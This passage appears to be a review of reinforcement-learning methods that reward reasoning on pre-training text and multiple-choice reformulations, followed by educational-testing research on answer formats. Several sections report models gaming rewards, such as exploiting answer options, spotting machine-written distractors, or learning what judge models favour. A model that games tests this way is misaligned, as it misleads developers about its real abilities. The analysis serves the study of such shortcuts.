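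This reward automatically limits what the model can gain from trivial words. If the copy gives "ing" a probability of 0.98, the reward for any reasoning is at most −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. RLP also omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which would magnify such small differences. RLP therefore doesn't need to filter out trivial words, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues picked one random token in each document.

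They also compared the two rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using the same data and the same number of rewarded tokens. The model's average score on mathematics and science tests rose from 34.2 to 42.9 with RLP, but only to 35.7 with exact matching. On OmniMATH, the corpus that Dong and colleagues used, the gap was only 1.7 points. Exact matching may suffer more with a small base model, because the model is rarely right and most groups then score all zeros. Dong and colleagues had started with a model that could already reason.

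### A whole sentence

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLPT, a method that alternates between two tasks. The policy either predicts the next sentence or fills in a missing sentence while also seeing the sentence after it.

Two people rarely write the same sentence, so a judge model checks the prediction's meaning instead of requiring an exact match. It compares the prediction with several sentences of the real text and gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the beginning of that text. An earlier version compared the prediction with only one sentence. It rejected many good predictions because they continued into the next sentence, and sentences varied in how much they contained, from a single formula to the solution of a whole subproblem. Giving the judge more of the text improved results on mathematics tests.

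A judge brings back the risk of false accepts, which Dong and colleagues had wanted to avoid by using a rule. It also still insists on the author's meaning, so it accepts a paraphrase but rejects a different sentence that would have served equally well. (Offering the hidden sentence among several options would remove the need for a judge, but the policy would then be choosing a sentence instead of writing one.)

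Qwen3-4B-Base, first fine-tuned to follow instructions, improved from 59.7 to 64.8 on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3 to 39.4 on GPQA-Diamond. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.4 and 2.0 points on the same tests. Llama-3.2-3B's GPQA-Diamond score rose the most, from 16.7 to 28.3, but much of that gain probably came from learning to give a valid answer at all, since guessing among the four options would score 25%. The training data also included selected mathematics questions with answers, so plain text may not account for all of the gains in mathematics.

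### Whether the gain is worth the cost

Generating all this reasoning takes a lot of compute. For each rewarded token, RLP can generate up to 16 × 2,048, or about 33,000, tokens of reasoning, and Reinforcement Pre-Training up to about 66,000. Shortening the reasoning reduces the compute but can make the model worse. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues limited each chain to 512 tokens, the trained model averaged 24.7, well below the untrained model's 34.0. With a limit of 2,048 tokens it averaged 42.2, and doubling that limit added almost nothing.

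A developer could spend the same computing power on ordinary pre-training, so that is the natural baseline. Three of the papers include some version of it:

| Experiment | Before | Ordinary next-token training | Reasoning before prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 14B model, same text | 51.2 | 10.7 | 56.3 |
| Xing and colleagues, 4B model, same text | 32.4 | 15.9 | 39.6 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 1.7B model, same text | 34.2 | 35.0 | 43.4 |
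| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 1.7B model, same computing power | 34.2 | 38.0 | 43.4 |

(The tests differ from paper to paper, so only comparisons within a row make sense.)

In the top two rows, ordinary training badly damaged the model, so outscoring it there is not much of an achievement. The last row is the most informative because it compares the two methods at equal computation. RLP trained on 170 million tokens of text and ordinary training used 6 billion, yet RLP finished 5.3 points ahead. That RLP run used questions and worked reasoning, but RLP did nearly as well when trained on web text, averaging 42.1. Li and colleagues' tables have no baseline matched for computation.

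But much of this lead disappears after further training. Developers normally follow pre-training with fine-tuning on worked examples and then RLVR, both of which also teach a model to reason. Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to an unfinished version of Nemotron-Nano-12B and compared it with the finished base model. The RLP model led by 18.5 points before these later stages and by 2.8 points after them. The researchers describe the gains as compounding, but the gap narrowed as both models' scores rose. On science questions, with scores averaged over four sampled answers, the model without RLP finished ahead, 66.9 to 64.8.

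The finished model had trained on about 200 billion more tokens, so the comparison was not biased toward RLP. If the compute ratio measured on the small model holds here, the RLP run used about as much compute as ordinary training on 9 billion tokens.

RLVR also narrowed the lead in two of the other papers. Xing and colleagues' average lead fell from 7.3 points to 2.6, and Li and colleagues' lead on AIME 2024, the 30-problem competition, fell from 6.6 to 2.3. Dong and colleagues' lead was 5.1 points before RLVR and 5.6 after, but their RLVR stage used only 256 questions and the test had 200. Two or three extra points may well be worthwhile, particularly when questions with known answers are scarce. But a longer RLVR stage might shrink the lead further, and Xing and colleagues' stage lasted only 400 steps.

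Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *LoopRPT* (2026) adapts the approach to models that pass their input through the same layers several times, but its models have only 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and its training text is mostly OmniMATH. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tests the alternative of leaving pre-training unchanged and starting ordinary RLVR sooner. RLVR improved GSM8K scores when it began after 4 billion tokens of pre-training, much earlier than most developers would try it.

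A model that must think before every token, as Quiet-STaR's does, also takes more compute to run. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) adds a final training stage in which the model goes back to predicting without written thoughts. The later methods avoid this problem because a user can run the trained model like any other reasoning model.

### The next chapter of a novel

Most of these experiments measure success on mathematics and multiple-choice tests. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, Gurung and Lapata (2025) tried the idea on fiction, where no test of correctness exists. They bought 30 novels published in or after 2024, so that the books were unlikely to be in the models' original training data. They used 22 of the novels for training, which gave 1,004 chapters to predict.

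The policy receives a sketch of the whole story, a summary so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model then reads the real next chapter, and a program measures how much the plan reduces its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. The improvement is:

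I = 1 − (perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it)

A plan's reward is 0 if the improvement is under 0.05%, 0.5 from there to 1%, 0.9 from 1% to 2%, and 1 above that. These percentages are small because the improvement is averaged over a whole chapter. If g is the average gain in log-probability per token, the improvement is I = 1 − e^(−g), so a 2% improvement requires a g of about 0.02. A plan could achieve that by doubling the probability of one token in 34 and leaving the rest unchanged. Like RLP, this method rewards the gain in log-probability, but it averages the gain over thousands of tokens and then converts it to one of four reward values.

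After training, the frozen model wrote chapters from the new plans, and people who work in creative writing compared them with chapters from other versions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, readers had an estimated 76.5% chance of preferring the trained version to chapters written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance of preferring it to chapters written from an untrained model's plans. The second comparison isolates the effect of training, but the evidence is weak. Each comparison used 20 pairs, so 65% corresponds to 13 wins, and if readers had no preference, the trained version would still win at least 13 times about 13% of the time.

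Compared with chapters written without a plan, the trained version did best on creativity and language, at about 80% each, and was close to even on plot and character. That is odd for a method that trains plans, though both versions already had a synopsis of what should happen.

The reward is only loosely related to what readers liked, with a rank correlation of 0.33 between the improvement in perplexity and the readers' choices across 60 comparisons. A plan can make the real chapter more predictable just by naming the right people and places, which does little to improve a new chapter. Readers almost always preferred the real chapters to anything the models wrote, so the models still had plenty to learn from imitating novelists. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) later reused the task and the reward.

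### When the author could have written something else

The synopsis makes next-chapter prediction much less open-ended. Without it, the heroine might leave town, confess or fall ill, and the real chapter would show only which of these the novelist chose. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) objects to the whole approach on similar grounds, arguing that a single fixed continuation is a crude target because a text has many valid ones. The paper returns to training on mathematics problems with definite answers.

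The harm this does depends on the reward. Suppose writers use "large" 40% of the time in some context, and "big", "wide" and "vast" 20% each. A policy that predicts the words in those proportions will match the hidden word 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 28% of the time, while one that always predicts "large" will match it 40% of the time. Rewarding exact matches therefore trains the policy to always predict the most common word.

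RLP's reward does not have this bias. If the no-reasoning copy already predicts the right proportions, reasoning that raises "large" to 85% and cuts the others to 5% each will earn, on average, 0.4 × ln(0.85/0.4) + 0.6 × ln(0.05/0.2), or about −0.53. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the reduction in the policy's prediction loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones. Once they match, no reasoning can earn a positive average reward. The reward then does not train the policy to prefer the best of the four words, because the text does not show which is best.

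Errors in the text are a bigger problem because they can make the reward favor the wrong answer. On a web page that Zelikman and colleagues use as an example, a student's question gives the formula of magnesium nitride as MgN₂, and a later answer corrects it to Mg₃N₂. If the hidden text is the first formula, a policy gets more reward for predicting the student's mistake than for predicting the correct formula. For a developer who wants correct chemistry, this is a false reject, and it can happen whether the prediction is scored by exact match or by probability. Filtering the corpus helps only if the filter can recognize the mistake.

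Dong and colleagues argue that reasoning about the next token encourages deeper understanding than memorizing it. Their examples give mixed support for this. In one, the text is a lesson on the magnitude of vectors, and the policy has to continue the phrase "go over some". Its reasoning covers which words commonly follow, how such lessons are usually organized and how the headings are formatted, but it never needs to calculate a magnitude.

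They also report that the trained policy used 162% more "hypothesis" phrases than the original model when solving problems. But the phrases they counted were "probably" and "something like", which one would expect from any model guessing somebody's next word.

Li and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which the text evaluates two integrals and the next sentence states the Fourier transform that follows from them. To predict that sentence, the policy has to combine the results correctly, so imitating the author here requires understanding the mathematics. This may be why the gains show up on mathematics and science tests.

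Suppose a consultant's memo lists a shop's costs and prices, then gives its break-even sales and recommends closing the shop. The policy can calculate the break-even figure from the costs and prices. For the recommendation, it is rewarded for predicting what this consultant would advise, whether or not the advice was good.

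## Recasting tasks as multiple choice

A policy's guess at a hidden sentence is hard to score because the author could have continued in another way. If the policy picks the real sentence from a list that includes several wrong ones, a program can score the choice by comparing its letter with the correct one. This works in any subject, and a paraphrase can no longer cause a false reject. But the policy is now rewarded for choosing a sentence rather than writing one, so a developer who trains it this way is assuming that getting better at recognizing good work will also make it better at producing it.

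### Picking the better of two responses

In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, recast creative writing and open-ended questions as multiple choice. They started with about 20,000 triples from public preference datasets, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. In their method, VMR-RLVR, the policy reads the prompt and both responses in random order, reasons about which is better, and finishes with a letter. It earns a reward of 1 for choosing the preferred response and 0 otherwise. The researchers dropped questions that the model already got right more than 85% of the time.

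"Correct" here only means that the policy's answer matches a preference label. The label may reflect a real difference in quality, personal taste or a mistake, and the checker treats all three the same. In one of the paper's examples, the policy compares two recipes for herb tea, one using a saucepan and a sieve and the other a teapot and optional honey. The policy wavers, settles on the first recipe as more straightforward, and then gives the second as its final answer. If the label also favors the second, this attempt earns the full reward, and GRPO reinforces the reasoning even though it favored the first.

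Guessing is also a problem with two options, because a guess passes half the time and GRPO makes its largest updates at that pass rate. A pair whose options differ only in taste can therefore produce large updates from which the policy learns nothing useful.

When Zhang and colleagues trained on choices alone, the policy's responses became very short. They repaired this by adding a second term to the objective:

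J = E[V(choice)] + α × E[R(response)]

V is the 0-or-1 reward for the choice. R is the score that a reward model gives to a response the policy writes itself, and the weight α is 0.1. The second term uses only 5% of a prompt set, or about 1,000 prompts. (The length comparison uses each method's own training prompts, and picking a letter naturally takes fewer words than writing a story, so it does not show how much the policy's ordinary answers shrank.)

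The baseline was ordinary training with the same reward model on the full set of about 20,000 general prompts. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following.

| Starting model | Before | Reward model only | VMR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
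| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The gain over the baseline was 3.29 points for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, but only 0.50 for the non-reasoning model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that can already reason well.

These averages mix different scales. MT-Bench is scored out of 10 and AlpacaEval 2.0 as a percentage, and AlpacaEval alone supplies nearly half of the 3.29 points. Judge models score the open-ended benchmarks, so the gains there partly show that the policy has learned what judges like. Length probably does not explain the result, even though judges tend to favor long responses, because both trained models wrote responses of similar length. The gain was only 1.3 points on IFEval, which *GOPO* (2026) describes as partly checkable because its instructions include constraints such as a ban on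 commas.

Zhang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same triples to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. It reached only 33.77 on the 14B reasoning model. They argue that DPO overfits to text the policy didn't write, whereas comparing responses teaches the policy what makes one better.

But the DPO run also lacked the small reward-model term, which seems to matter a lot. When the 1,000 or so prompts came from the preference data instead of the general set, VMR-RLVR's average fell from 40.76 to 35.60, a drop larger than its lead over the baseline. It still beat reward-model training on the full set of preference-data prompts, which reached 33.85, so the choices may well have helped. A run with the small reward-model term and no choices would show how much they helped, but the results tables do not include one.

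### Hiding a reasoning step among wrong ones

Preference data is expensive to collect, but NVIDIA's method in *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) needs only a text that contains some reasoning. GPT-5 reads a worked solution, removes several consecutive important steps, and writes at least ten wrong replacements, called distractors, of similar style and length. The policy sees the text with a gap and picks the original passage from a shuffled list that includes the distractors.

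One source text explains why adding ammonia to copper sulfate solution gives a dark blue liquid. GPT-5 removed the step in which ammonia takes a hydrogen ion from water, leaving a hydroxide ion. In one distractor, ammonia loses a hydrogen ion to hydroxide, and in another it gives up an electron. To choose well, the policy has to use the next line of the explanation, which involves hydroxide.

Lu and colleagues built over 0.7 million tasks from texts that developers usually leave out of RLVR because nothing in them is easy to check. They used proofs from a mathematics forum, textbook answers that run to several paragraphs, and coding problems without tests. For noisier web pages, GPT-5 first extracted or summarized a useful passage, and the researchers then removed questions that the policy answered correctly in all 16 attempts.

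They also varied the number of options. With three options, most of the mathematics questions were too easy for their 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which eliminated options by looking for flaws and chose the one left. With nine, elimination worked less well because the policy would have to find flaws in eight options within the same output limit. More than 70% of the questions then produced both passes and fails, which GRPO needs.

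However, a policy can produce a mixture of passes and fails without reasoning. If it chose among nine options at random, 16 attempts would include at least one pass and one fail about 85% of the time. Guessing earns less reward on average with nine options than with three, but a question can look useful for training even when the policy is only guessing.

Lu and colleagues also tried a free-form version, in which the policy wrote the missing steps and a judge model compared them with the original. Over 83% of these questions gave no signal because every attempt failed. The policy had undergone so much reinforcement learning on ordinary problems that it tended to solve the whole problem from scratch instead of filling the gap. It failed largely because it didn't follow the instructions, so a model that follows instructions better might do well on the free-form version. Showing the options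 makes clear what kind of answer belongs in the gap.

### What the hidden steps taught

The policy, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had trained for over 20,000 GPU hours and stopped improving. It now always passed or always failed about three quarters of its 136,000 training examples. Lu and colleagues trained it for another 1,100 GPU hours, with and without the new questions.

| Area | Gain with old data only | Gain with hidden steps added |
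|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 2.71 |
| Coding | 0.95 | 2.12 |
| STEM | 0.13 | 3.48 |

The STEM gain is the largest, but it comes from GPQA Diamond, which is itself a four-option test. The mathematics and coding gains are smaller but better evidence of transfer, because the model has to produce an answer or a program. They are also clearly larger than those from the old data.

A stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, stopped improving after only about 300 steps on the old data. Further training on that data lowered its mathematics score by 1.29 points, while adding the new questions raised it by 2.18. The run with new questions had 270 extra steps and the other had 156, but it also did better in a separate comparison where both runs started afresh and had the same number of steps.

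These experiments compare new questions with old ones that the policy had little left to learn from. They show that developers can turn otherwise unused text into helpful training data. To show that multiple choice is the best use of that text, they would have to compare it with another conversion of the same text, such as short questions with reference answers.

Lu and colleagues also made about 180,000 questions from web pages on cybersecurity. After 100 training steps, the 4B model's average over three cybersecurity benchmarks rose from 74.55 to 78.99. Most of that gain came from CTI-MCQ, a multiple-choice test, where the model gained 10.35 points, compared with 2.27 on CyberMetric and 0.70 on SecEval. The result is useful if the goal is to answer such tests, but it is weak evidence that the model would write a better security report.

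### Choosing correctly without the question

A model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the right answer from the options alone, and tested it on questions it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | Accuracy from options alone |
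|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo supplying additional wrong ones. This made random guessing much less successful but made the right option easier to identify without the question, as the first two rows show. When a language model wrote the questions and all the options for an imitation of MMLU, the accuracy was 61%. Wrong answers written by a model seem to differ from right ones in ways that another model can learn.

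In *Golden Goose*, the right option is usually part of the source text and GPT-5 wrote all the wrong ones, so a policy could earn rewards by learning to spot the passage that GPT-5 didn't write. GPT-5 had instructions to match the style and length of the original, which should help, but MMLU-Pro shows that plausible distractors can still give the answer away. Training a policy with the surrounding text hidden would show how often this shortcut works.

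Chandak and colleagues note that a model that can see the question doesn't necessarily use the shortcut of guessing from the options. Without special training, their model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when shown the options alone. But RLVR could teach a model the shortcut, because it gives the same reward for a correct letter whether the model reasoned through the problem or noticed an odd phrase in the options.

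Reasoning models also use the options in more sophisticated ways. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on questions with and without options. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Working out an answer and picking the nearest option accounted for only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options but not without them.

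Multiple choice remained a good guide to free-text performance when a model did all its reasoning before seeing the options. Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" in some questions also made the options less useful as hints. A developer could build either precaution into training questions. The first is harder to apply to reasoning models, since they may start reasoning again once they see the options.

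A correct choice is therefore weak evidence that the model could have produced the answer. Chandak and colleagues compared a model's multiple-choice results with the correctness of its free-form answers on hard MATH problems. Agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, mostly because the model chose correct answers that it couldn't produce. On GPQA Diamond, models scored more than 20 points lower when they had to answer in their own words, which is a further reason for caution about *Golden Goose*'s STEM gain.

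### Better options or no options

Some developers respond by removing the options. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CrossThink*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of open and multiple-choice questions, then trained it again with all the options removed. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 55.66 to 56.87. Most of those benchmarks are themselves multiple choice, so training without options may have helped even on tests that have them. But the difference is small, and one of the seven tests seems to have only 40 questions, so a single answer changes its score by 2.5 points.

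In a separate comparison, answering with only the option's letter led to an average of 54.50, compared with 53.30 when the answer also repeated the option's text. The shorter answer helped because the checker required an exact match and rejected some attempts that chose the right option but copied its text imperfectly.

Training only on MMLU's multiple-choice questions lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 48.3 to 22.0, and even lowered its MMLU score, from 74.2 to 69.8. The format can't be the whole explanation, because training on a different set of multiple-choice questions, written by language models, raised the MATH-500 score to 54.2.

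Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, argue for keeping the options and improving them. They write the chance that faulty reasoning still leads to the right option as:

P = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model favors the right option despite its faulty reasoning, which it will do if the distractors are obviously wrong. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6, P is 0.55 with two options and 0.35 with ten. With two options, better distractors that reduce s to 0.2 also lower P to 0.35.

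DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged responses with a right answer but faulty reasoning, and people checked its judgments. Such responses made up 24.1% of the sample when questions had two options and 9.5% when they had ten.

They then trained two small models on two-option questions and tested them on ten-option ones. Pairing the right answer with the distractor least likely to mislead the model gave scores of 49.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.9 for Qwen2-7B. A random distractor gave 52.4 and 46.7, and the most misleading one gave 53.2 and 47.0. Avoiding weak distractors improved scores much more than finding the strongest ones. When trained with the weakest distractors, the models soon got many questions right on every attempt and wrote less reasoning.

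Models did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options, and worse as the difference grew. Guo and colleagues suspect the policy overfits to the number of choices. This is worrying because if moving from two options to ten is difficult, moving to a task with no options may be harder still.

One method repeatedly replaces a question's weakest distractor with one that the model wrongly picks more often. Qwen2-7B averaged 42.6 on five medical tests after training on medical questions revised this way, compared with 40.9 after training on the original questions and at most 40.9 after training on short-answer versions. Llama 3.1 8B also scored highest with the revised questions, averaging 51.9.

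That seems to contradict Akter and colleagues, but four of the five medical tests were multiple choice. On the fifth, PubMedQA, which requires short answers, Qwen did best with the improved options, while Llama scored 77.6 with them, slightly below its 78.0 before training and below all three short-answer versions.

Stronger distractors may also be correct. For 222 of 5,000 questions, the generator at some point proposed a "wrong" option that meant the same as the right one, such as thiamine for vitamin B1. Guo and colleagues used a check to remove such options. Lu and colleagues did not further process GPT-5's questions on mathematics, code and science, so some may penalize a correct choice.

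### Learning to write by learning to recognize

People usually find it easier to recognize good work than to produce it. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) hypothesized that language models, by contrast, acquire the ability to produce work more readily than the ability to understand it. If so, training a model to choose might improve a skill it is weak in. However, the large reasoning models that Raman and colleagues tested did far better at choosing than at answering freely.

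The best evidence that learning to judge answers can teach a model to produce them comes from mathematics. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 either to solve problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were correct. They balanced the judging examples so that half the solutions were correct, and dropped problems that the model never solved. The table gives average accuracy at solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

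| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to judge were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and they used shorter reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that models trained to solve did not judge as well as models trained to judge, and the table supports this for the two smaller models. But the 7B model's judging improved almost as much from training on solving as from training on judging.

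*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar use of judging in a much larger training program. When the policy stopped improving, the developers temporarily had it evaluate its own attempts, which sped up training and improved the answers it generated.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared models trained for different subjects and found that those with better task scores tended to be better at judging whether an attempt reached the right answer (a correlation of 0.63) but worse at judging the reasoning itself (−0.53).

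Mathematics is also a favorable case. A model often has to count to decide whether 14 is the right answer to a counting problem, so practice at judging is largely practice at solving. The label records whether the answer is correct, and the policy generates the solutions itself, so it learns about mistakes it actually makes. VMR-RLVR lacks both advantages because its labels are preferences and its responses come from existing datasets. Judging creative writing also involves less practice at the task itself, since a model can decide which of two poems is better without writing one.

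Comparing responses may still help with planning. Zhang and colleagues asked their trained models for a poem about missing classes that ends with a question about getting a refund. The model trained only with the reward model proposed broad themes, including "financial concern". The one trained on choices planned to begin with an empty classroom and move on to guilt and the passing of time, and it noted that the writer might be looking for closure. Comparing many poems might well teach this kind of planning. But the researchers picked this single example, and the model trained on choices had also been trained to write with the reward model.

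Another way to use comparisons is to have the policy write the responses and a judge model choose between them. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, to reduce its bias toward one position. Training excludes ties and gives the highest reward to the shortest winning response. This method trains the policy to write, but newly written responses have no stored labels, so the reward depends on the judge's preferences.

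## What educational testing found about multiple-choice and written answers

Schools replaced written answers with multiple choice long before AI developers did, and for much the same reasons. A clerk or a machine can mark the answers quickly, and every marker gives the same score. Hift (2014), in *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, traces the format's use in education to Frederick J. Kelly in 1914. Researchers have since given many thousands of students both kinds of question to find out what changes when multiple choice replaces written answers.

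### What a score is supposed to measure

Testing researchers call a question "constructed response" if the test taker has to produce the answer instead of selecting it from a short list. The researcher Randy Bennett applies the term to everything from slightly altered multiple-choice items to complex performances, so it covers both a number written in a box and a three-page essay. Much of the disagreement in this literature arises because some studies compare multiple choice with short answers and others compare it with essays.

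A "construct" is an ability that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as reading comprehension or clinical judgment. A test has construct validity to the extent that the evidence supports treating its scores as a measure of that ability. The psychologist Samuel Messick described two main threats to construct validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the ability, as when a writing test covers only punctuation. The coverage gap of a proxy task is another example. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something other than the ability, as when a physics question is so wordy that weak readers miss it, or when a test taker spots the right option because it is the longest.

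To decide whether two formats measure the same ability, Messick asks in *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation Across Multiple Methods* (1991) whether their scores agree closely enough with each other and differ enough from scores for other abilities. Agreement is never perfect, because every score includes some luck. Researchers therefore estimate what the correlation would be if neither test had any random error:

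corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

A test's reliability is the expected correlation between its scores and those from an equivalent test, so a test with no random error has a reliability of 1. Suppose a multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.9, an essay test has a reliability of 0.6, and their scores correlate at 0.67. The corrected correlation is 0.67/√(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.91. The formats can therefore seem to differ a good deal or hardly at all, depending on whether a writer reports the raw or the corrected correlation.

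### The same material in both formats

For *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, Traub and Fisher (1977) wrote two sets of mathematical reasoning questions and two sets of verbal comprehension questions. They put each set into three formats: constructed response, ordinary multiple choice, and a version named after the psychologist Clyde Coombs, in which pupils cross out every option they know to be wrong. They gave all 12 tests to 199 eighth-graders.

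Traub and Fisher found no evidence that the formats measured different abilities in mathematics, but in verbal comprehension, constructed response differed from both kinds of multiple choice. They also looked for a general ability with one format across both subjects and found at most a weak one. With only 199 pupils, they could have missed moderate differences.

Bennett, Rock and Wang (1990), in *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, studied the Advanced Placement (AP) computer science exam, which American high school students take after a year-long college-level course. They compared two statistical models of the scores, one with a single ability behind both the multiple-choice and written sections and one with a separate ability for each. The single-ability model fit better in both random halves of the sample. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising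 Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, analyzed the computer science and chemistry exams and concluded that the written sections measured mostly the same proficiency as the multiple-choice ones.

*A Comparison of Open-Ended and Multiple-Choice Question Formats for the Quantitative Section* (Bridgeman, 1993) compared mathematics questions with and without answer options for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. When there were no options, test takers filled in their numerical answers on a machine-readable grid. Results on some individual questions differed between the formats, but total scores in the two formats had very similar correlations with other test scores and with college grades.

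Michael Rodriguez pooled studies of this kind in 2003. Hift gives his corrected correlations between the two formats as 0.92 when both used the same question text, or "stem", and 0.85 when they did not. Rodriguez had already said that the two formats measure the same thinking "if we write them to do so", as quoted in *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment* (Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor, 2007).

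The best-controlled comparisons use the same question stem in both formats, which also makes them the narrowest. A question that works with a list of options usually has a short, definite answer, so removing the options leaves a task that a reference-answer checker could mark, not an essay question.

Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner (2023), in *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, combined 102 studies and found an average correlation of 0.67 between the formats. This is compatible with Rodriguez's result, which was also 0.67 before correction for random error. Breuer and colleagues made no such correction, and they removed correlations above 0.90 as outliers, which would have lowered their average.

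Breuer and colleagues also found that people scored 0.65 standard deviations higher on multiple-choice questions than on written ones. The gap was 0.52 when the two formats used the same question stems and 0.88 when they did not. True-or-false questions had the largest gap, 1.51, based on only five comparisons. A higher average doesn't show that the formats measure different abilities. If seeing the options raised every student's score by 10 points, their ranking would stay the same. The same caution applies to language models, whose scores also fall without the options.

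### Essays, and the trouble with marking them

When the written answers are essays, how closely their scores correlate with multiple-choice scores depends heavily on the subject. *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* gives corrected correlations between the multiple-choice and written sections of AP exams from 2008 to 2010, most based on 20,000 students.

| AP exam | Corrected correlation between formats |
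|---|---|
| Physics B | 0.96 |
| US History | 0.91 |
| European History | 0.89 and 0.92 |
| World History | 0.89 and 0.91 |
| English Language | 0.81 and 0.81 |
| English Literature | 0.77 and 0.78 |

(Two figures mean that the data covered two years' exams.)

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two abilities have in common. That share is about 92% in physics and about 60% in English literature, so about 40% of the variation in the ability behind students' English literature essays had no linear relation to their multiple-choice ability. These figures are corrected for unreliable marking, though the correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates.

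Stevens and Clauser's *Multitrait-Multimethod Comparisons of Selected and Constructed Response Assessments of Language Achievement* found a much bigger gap among children in a large school district in the American Southwest. The children took multiple-choice language tests in third grade and submitted an essay in fourth. Markers gave each essay separate scores for development, word usage, sentence formation and mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation. The study used two samples of about 4,000 children each.

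| Average correlation between scores | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different formats | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Different skills, different formats | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Different skills, same format | 0.64 | 0.57 |

On average, a child's multiple-choice score for a skill predicted their essay score for that skill no better than it predicted their essay scores for the other skills. This may be partly because markers who liked an essay gave it high scores on all four scales, which would raise the correlations within the written format and blur the differences between skills. The delay between the two tests and the coarse one-to-three scale would also have weakened the agreement across formats. The study is therefore better evidence that the two sets of scores are not interchangeable than that the children had two unrelated abilities.

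Measuring ability precisely with written answers also takes a lot of testing time. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1994) analyzed AP Chemistry results from 18,462 students. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) reports that multiple choice in that analysis supplied 8 to 19 times as much information per minute of testing, where information is 1 divided by the square of the standard error. For a student of average ability, an essay exam would need to be about 20 times as long as a multiple-choice exam to be equally precise. But the ratio depends on the kind of written question. In a computerized science test for schoolchildren, the advantage of multiple choice was at most twofold, and one of six comparisons favored the written questions.

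Some testing researchers conclude that a precise measure of nearly the right ability can be better than a rough measure of exactly the right one. For example, if a multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.9 and the ability it measures correlates at 0.85 with the ability the examiner wants to measure, its scores will correlate with the wanted ability at 0.85 × √0.9, or about 0.81. If an essay test measures exactly the right ability but has a reliability of 0.5, its scores will correlate with that ability at √0.5, or about 0.71.

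The argument is sound for ranking students after one exam. It's weaker for training. Random marking errors tend to cancel out over thousands of graded attempts, but a student or model can practice on any number of multiple-choice questions without being tested on the part of writing that the format leaves out.

Examiners have tried to make written answers more reliable by breaking an essay into short questions with a fixed marking scheme, but the answers can become easier to mark because the questions are less demanding. Hift describes one set of final medical examinations in which only 25% of the structured written questions tested more than factual recall, compared with over half of the multiple-choice questions. An earlier study found that as examiners added more questions, they tended to replace those that required reasoning with questions about facts.

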